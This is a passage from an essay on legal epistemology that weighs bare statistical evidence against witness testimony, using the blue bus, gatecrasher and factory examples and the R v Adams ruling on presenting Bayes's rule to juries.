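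If the bus was grey, the probability that the witness does not call it blue is 1 − f, or 0.8. Her report has a likelihood ratio of h/f, or 4, while the traffic share has a ratio of 1 because it is equally probable whichever bus was responsible. The final probability is 0.8 in both trials despite this difference. The jurors who hear the witness move from 0.5 to 0.8 because of evidence connected with this accident, whereas the jurors in the other trial start at 0.8.

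This difference is real but hard to turn into a rule for verdicts. Suppose 79 per cent of the buses are blue, and a very poor witness says the bus was blue. She says "blue" for 51 per cent of blue buses (h = 0.51) and 48 per cent of grey ones (f = 0.48), so her report raises the probability only from 0.79 to 0.80. The report is still barely sensitive, because she would more often than not have said something else if the bus had been grey. If sensitive evidence is all that a verdict needs, her nearly worthless testimony is enough to turn a losing case into a winning one.

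A stricter rule would require the verdict itself to be sensitive, meaning that the court would probably have decided otherwise if the bus had been grey. This has an odd result, because a larger share of blue buses makes the Blue company's responsibility more probable but can make the verdict insensitive. If 90 per cent of the buses are blue and the original witness, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, says that the bus was blue, the probability that it was blue rises to 0.97. If she had said "grey", the probability would still have been 0.69, and a court that used a threshold of 0.5 would have held the company liable anyway.

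Enoch and colleagues could correctly answer that a court with a rule against relying on statistics alone would not have found against Blue if the witness had said "grey". But the verdict is then sensitive because the court already follows the rule, so its sensitivity can't be the reason for adopting the rule.

Gardiner raises a different problem. Suppose the bus was grey and the witness honestly called it blue. Her testimony is then not sensitive, because the bus was grey and she still said "blue". On this definition, no mistaken verdict can rest on sensitive evidence, although courts sometimes reach mistaken verdicts on evidence that fully justified them. Stating the idea in terms of f avoids the problem, since the witness's f is 0.2 whether or not her report is true. But f is a probability, and the aim was to find something other than probability that distinguishes testimony from statistics.

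### Incentives

Enoch and colleagues did not think that sensitivity alone could justify the law's preference. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they recall insisting on this and warn against making a fetish of knowledge. They justified the preference by its effect on incentives. If a court would convict someone on statistics whether or not he broke the law, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to obey the law.

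The incentive argument is strongest for the Grey company. If courts decided every unexplained accident by market share, Grey would never pay for one and would have less reason to train its drivers. Gardiner replies that most accidents leave other evidence, so Grey's drivers would still have to be careful. Most crimes also differ from gatecrashing at a crowded concert, because there would be no crime to investigate if the offender had not acted. For such crimes, the argument gives courts no reason to reject statistics. Enoch and colleagues accept this for crimes that nobody else would have committed, but Gardiner points out that these include nearly all thefts and assaults.

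### Errors that call for an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith says that evidence gives a conclusion "normic support" if the conclusion would normally be true given that evidence, so that an exception would need an explanation. If a witness says the bus that hit the pedestrian was blue and it was grey, her mistake needs an explanation. She may have lied, or the street lights may have changed how the colour looked. If the evidence is only that 80 per cent of the buses are blue, and a grey one hit the pedestrian, there is nothing to explain. A post on Oxford University Press's blog compares relying on the share of buses to taking a gamble and losing.

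Smith's account matches the way people talk about mistakes, and it allows for justified verdicts that turn out to be wrong. It is less convincing for a witness with a known error rate. If the attendant misrecords one bus in five, another wrong entry is no more surprising than a grey bus on a road where one bus in five is grey. His mistake presumably has a cause, such as glare on the window, but the grey bus is also there for a reason, such as the company's timetable. Smith's account depends on a difference between failures of a process and ordinary variation, and that difference is less clear when a witness often makes mistakes.

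Gardiner also finds technical problems with Smith's definition, under which any fact seems to support a conclusion that is almost always true, even if the two are unrelated. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support can't explain why people refuse to rely on statistics. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts that some purely statistical evidence gives normic support and argues that it can therefore meet legal standards of proof. If Silva is right, Smith's idea may still hold, but it no longer separates statistics from testimony.

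### Whether the evidence is specific enough

Di Bello argues in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough* that bare statistics leave the accusation too unspecific. In the main example, 99 of a factory's 100 workers attack and kill a guard. A poor-quality video shows that one worker refused to take part, but not which one. The police pick a worker at random, and the probability that he is guilty is 0.99. The evidence supports only the claim that he helped to kill the guard, and doesn't show whether he held the guard, punched him or urged the others on. Di Bello argues that a prosecutor must give the defendant an account of what he did.

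A statistic is also not enough when it singles out one person. Suppose two customers are alone in a shop and an expensive dress disappears. One of them, Feira, has stolen before, and studies show that people like her steal on 99 of every 100 unsupervised visits. The figure distinguishes her from the other customer but doesn't distinguish this visit from her others. Di Bello would accept statistics when the accusation concerns a pattern. If far more patients die on one nurse's randomly assigned shifts than on anyone else's, and other explanations have been ruled out, the figures could support a charge of exposing patients to a higher risk of death, though not a charge of killing any particular patient.

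This account explains the factory case well without treating statistics as a special kind of evidence, since a witness who saw the defendant only near the scene of a robbery also leaves most of the accusation unproved. It explains the bus case less well. Di Bello measures specificity by the story that the evidence can support, and the evidence in both trials supports the same story, that a blue bus hit the pedestrian, with the same probability. The witness adds nothing about how it happened. Di Bello confines the argument to criminal trials and tentatively suggests that civil courts should be more willing to accept statistics.

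Pundik's *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* gives a moral reason for excluding evidence such as Feira's record. Her record is predictive evidence, which is used to infer what a person is likely to do from her traits, whereas fingerprints and eyewitness reports are traces of what she did. Pundik argues that criminal courts implicitly treat culpable acts as free, and free acts as having no probability. This is a large metaphysical commitment. Even if free acts have no objective chance, jurors can still have degrees of belief about an act that has already happened, and they need those degrees of belief to weigh the fingerprints too.

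### The witness's record is a statistic

A sceptic can deny that the two kinds of evidence differ. The attendant's 80 per cent describes his earlier log entries, not the one he made at 11.30 that day. Jurors who rely on it place his entry in a class of entries, just as they would place the accident in a class of bus journeys. Either way, one in five of their conclusions will be wrong. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers the possibility that people just notice the risk of error more when the evidence makes it explicit. If every witness had to begin by stating her false-positive rate, jurors might become as reluctant to rely on witnesses as on market shares.

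Di Bello accepts that a witness's error rates are long-run statistics and that courts can't avoid relying on them, but replies that lawyers can test this particular testimony in cross-examination by asking how far away the witness was and how long she looked. Jurors interpret the answers using further generalisations, such as that people see badly from a distance, but the answers can still move h and f away from the average. The Blue company can't question the proportion of blue buses in the same way, though it could produce a timetable showing that its buses were elsewhere.

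This suggests that part of the difference is how complete the evidence is. A claimant who offers only a market share usually hasn't looked hard for other evidence, and jurors may hold that against her. Di Bello repeats an anecdote about a drink-driving trial in which the arresting officer described the driver's breath and his performance in a roadside test. The jurors expected to hear a breathalyser result, did not get one, and acquitted. But completeness can't be the whole answer, because the puzzle remains even if everyone agrees there is no more evidence to find.

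The strength of the evidence may matter more than its type. *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* adds statistics to a bus case in which the Blue company runs 75 per cent of the buses and the Red company runs the rest. The guilty bus left tyre marks of a brand that 90 per cent of blue buses and 5 per cent of red ones use. It also lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96 per cent of blue buses and 2 per cent of red ones. If tyres and hubcaps are conditionally independent given the company, the odds that the bus was blue are 2,592 to 1.

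| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on blue | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buses | | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Tyre marks | 18 | 54 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Hubcap | 48 | 2,592 to 1 | 0.9996 |

Hardly anyone would deny the injured pedestrian compensation at this point, although every item of evidence is a statistic. The paper concludes that the leading theories can't easily explain the change, and suggests that jurors look for a convincing story. The sensitivity account can explain the change better than this implies, because a red bus would probably not have left the tyre marks and hubcap. But the same was true of Wells's tyre tracks, which did not persuade his participants at 0.8. The simplest reading of the two cases is that people distrust statistics most when the remaining doubt is easy to see, and less as that doubt shrinks.

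### Whether a threshold is enough

Many writers interpret standards of proof as probability thresholds. The usual argument compares the harms of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a wrongful finding against the defendant is k times as bad as a wrongful finding in the defendant's favour, and let p be the probability that the claim is true. The expected harm of finding against the defendant is k(1 − p), and the expected harm of finding for the defendant is p. It is therefore better to find against the defendant when

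p > k / (k + 1)

If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual reading of the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rises to 0.91. Gardiner reports that writers commonly put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 to 95 per cent, and the intermediate American standard of "clear and convincing evidence" at 65 to 75 per cent.

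On this reasoning, the bus company's market share should be enough. In 100 accidents with no other evidence, a court that always blamed Blue would be wrong about 20 times, while one that always rejected the claim against Blue would be wrong about 80 times, each time leaving an injured person without compensation. Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes further and argues that statistics alone should be able to support a criminal conviction.

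The two kinds of evidence can produce the same number of mistakes but distribute them differently. On the statistic alone, Blue would wrongly pay in 20 of those 100 accidents and Grey would never pay. If the companies were the same size and a witness with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 saw each accident, there would also be about 20 wrong findings, about ten against each company. This seems a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently when similar cases recur, but a weak one for a single accident. Pardo (2026) discusses the allocation of errors alongside statistical evidence and standards of proof.

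Another worry is that a threshold could justify verdicts that can't all be right. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) discusses L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers could sue every spectator and win each time, because the probability that any given spectator didn't pay is 0.501. The probabilities are consistent, but the organisers would collect 499 payments that nobody owed. In the factory, convicting all 100 workers would certainly convict an innocent one. Yet in 100 unrelated trials, each with a 0.99 probability of guilt, there is a 63 per cent chance of convicting at least one innocent person, and the expected number of wrongful convictions is one, as in the factory. The factory convictions look worse mainly because the court would know that one of them was wrong.

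Kotsoglou thinks no calculation can settle the matter, and that requiring evidence about the individual is a political choice that reflects respect for personal autonomy. An American appeal court imposed such a requirement in the *Shonubi* case, and the trial judge followed it but objected that it had no legal basis. English courts have wavered over DNA, which Kotsoglou treats as statistical evidence. The Court of Appeal once held that a DNA match was not enough by itself for a conviction, but later said that no legal principle stops a jury from considering a case that depends only on the defendant's DNA on an object left at the scene.

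The most defensible view is that a verdict requires a high enough probability, but that this is not always sufficient. A court can also ask whether the parties have produced the evidence they reasonably could, and whether a criminal charge specifies what the defendant did. Neither requirement depends on testimony being a different kind of evidence from statistics. If both are met in a civil case, the argument for refusing to act on a probability of 0.8 is weak.

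### Bayes's rule before a jury

Probability may matter to a verdict even if jurors shouldn't calculate it. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal considered Denis Adams's conviction for rape. The prosecution relied on a DNA match and said that only one in 200 million unrelated men would share the profile. The victim had failed to pick Adams out at an identity parade and said that he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence called a statistician to show the jurors how to combine this evidence using Bayes's rule.

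The defence had good reason to do so, because the figure of 200 million can lead jurors into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the probability that an innocent man would match for the probability that a man who matches is innocent. Suppose a juror begins with odds of 1 to 200,000 that Adams was the attacker. The juror thinks the victim would fail to identify him 10 per cent of the time if he was guilty and 90 per cent if he was innocent, which divides the odds by 9. The juror also thinks the alibi is half as likely if he was guilty as if he was innocent, which divides the odds by 2, to 1 to 3.6 million. The DNA evidence then gives the following results.

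| Unrelated men who would match | Odds on guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 0.36 |

The defence disputed the prosecution's figure, and the table shows how much could depend on that dispute.

The court strongly disapproved of the method. It thought that Bayes's rule would involve jurors in needless complexity and distract them from their task of weighing the evidence together using common sense. It objected that the rule was too rigid, because jurors would have to assess each item separately, and that exact figures would conceal the judgments behind them. Jurors who disagreed about a figure could perhaps average their estimates, but the average might represent nobody's opinion. The court quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained how to weigh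 the evidence without the rule. A second jury also heard about the method and convicted Adams. The court dismissed his next appeal and said that juries should not hear such evidence in similar cases.

The complaint about rigidity is mistaken, since Bayes's rule can allow for connections between items, as it did with Pelser and Wade. Jurors can also use ranges to make their judgments visible. The practical objection is much stronger. Twelve untrained people would have to agree on several uncertain probabilities, and one badly chosen value could change the result. But later juries still hear numbers even when they are not given the rule. Jurors told that one man in many millions would match must weigh that figure against evidence such as a failed identification or an alibi, with only common sense to guide them. A judge who sits alone and gives written reasons is better placed to use the rule,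 and Hunt and Mostyn defend it for judges' findings of fact.
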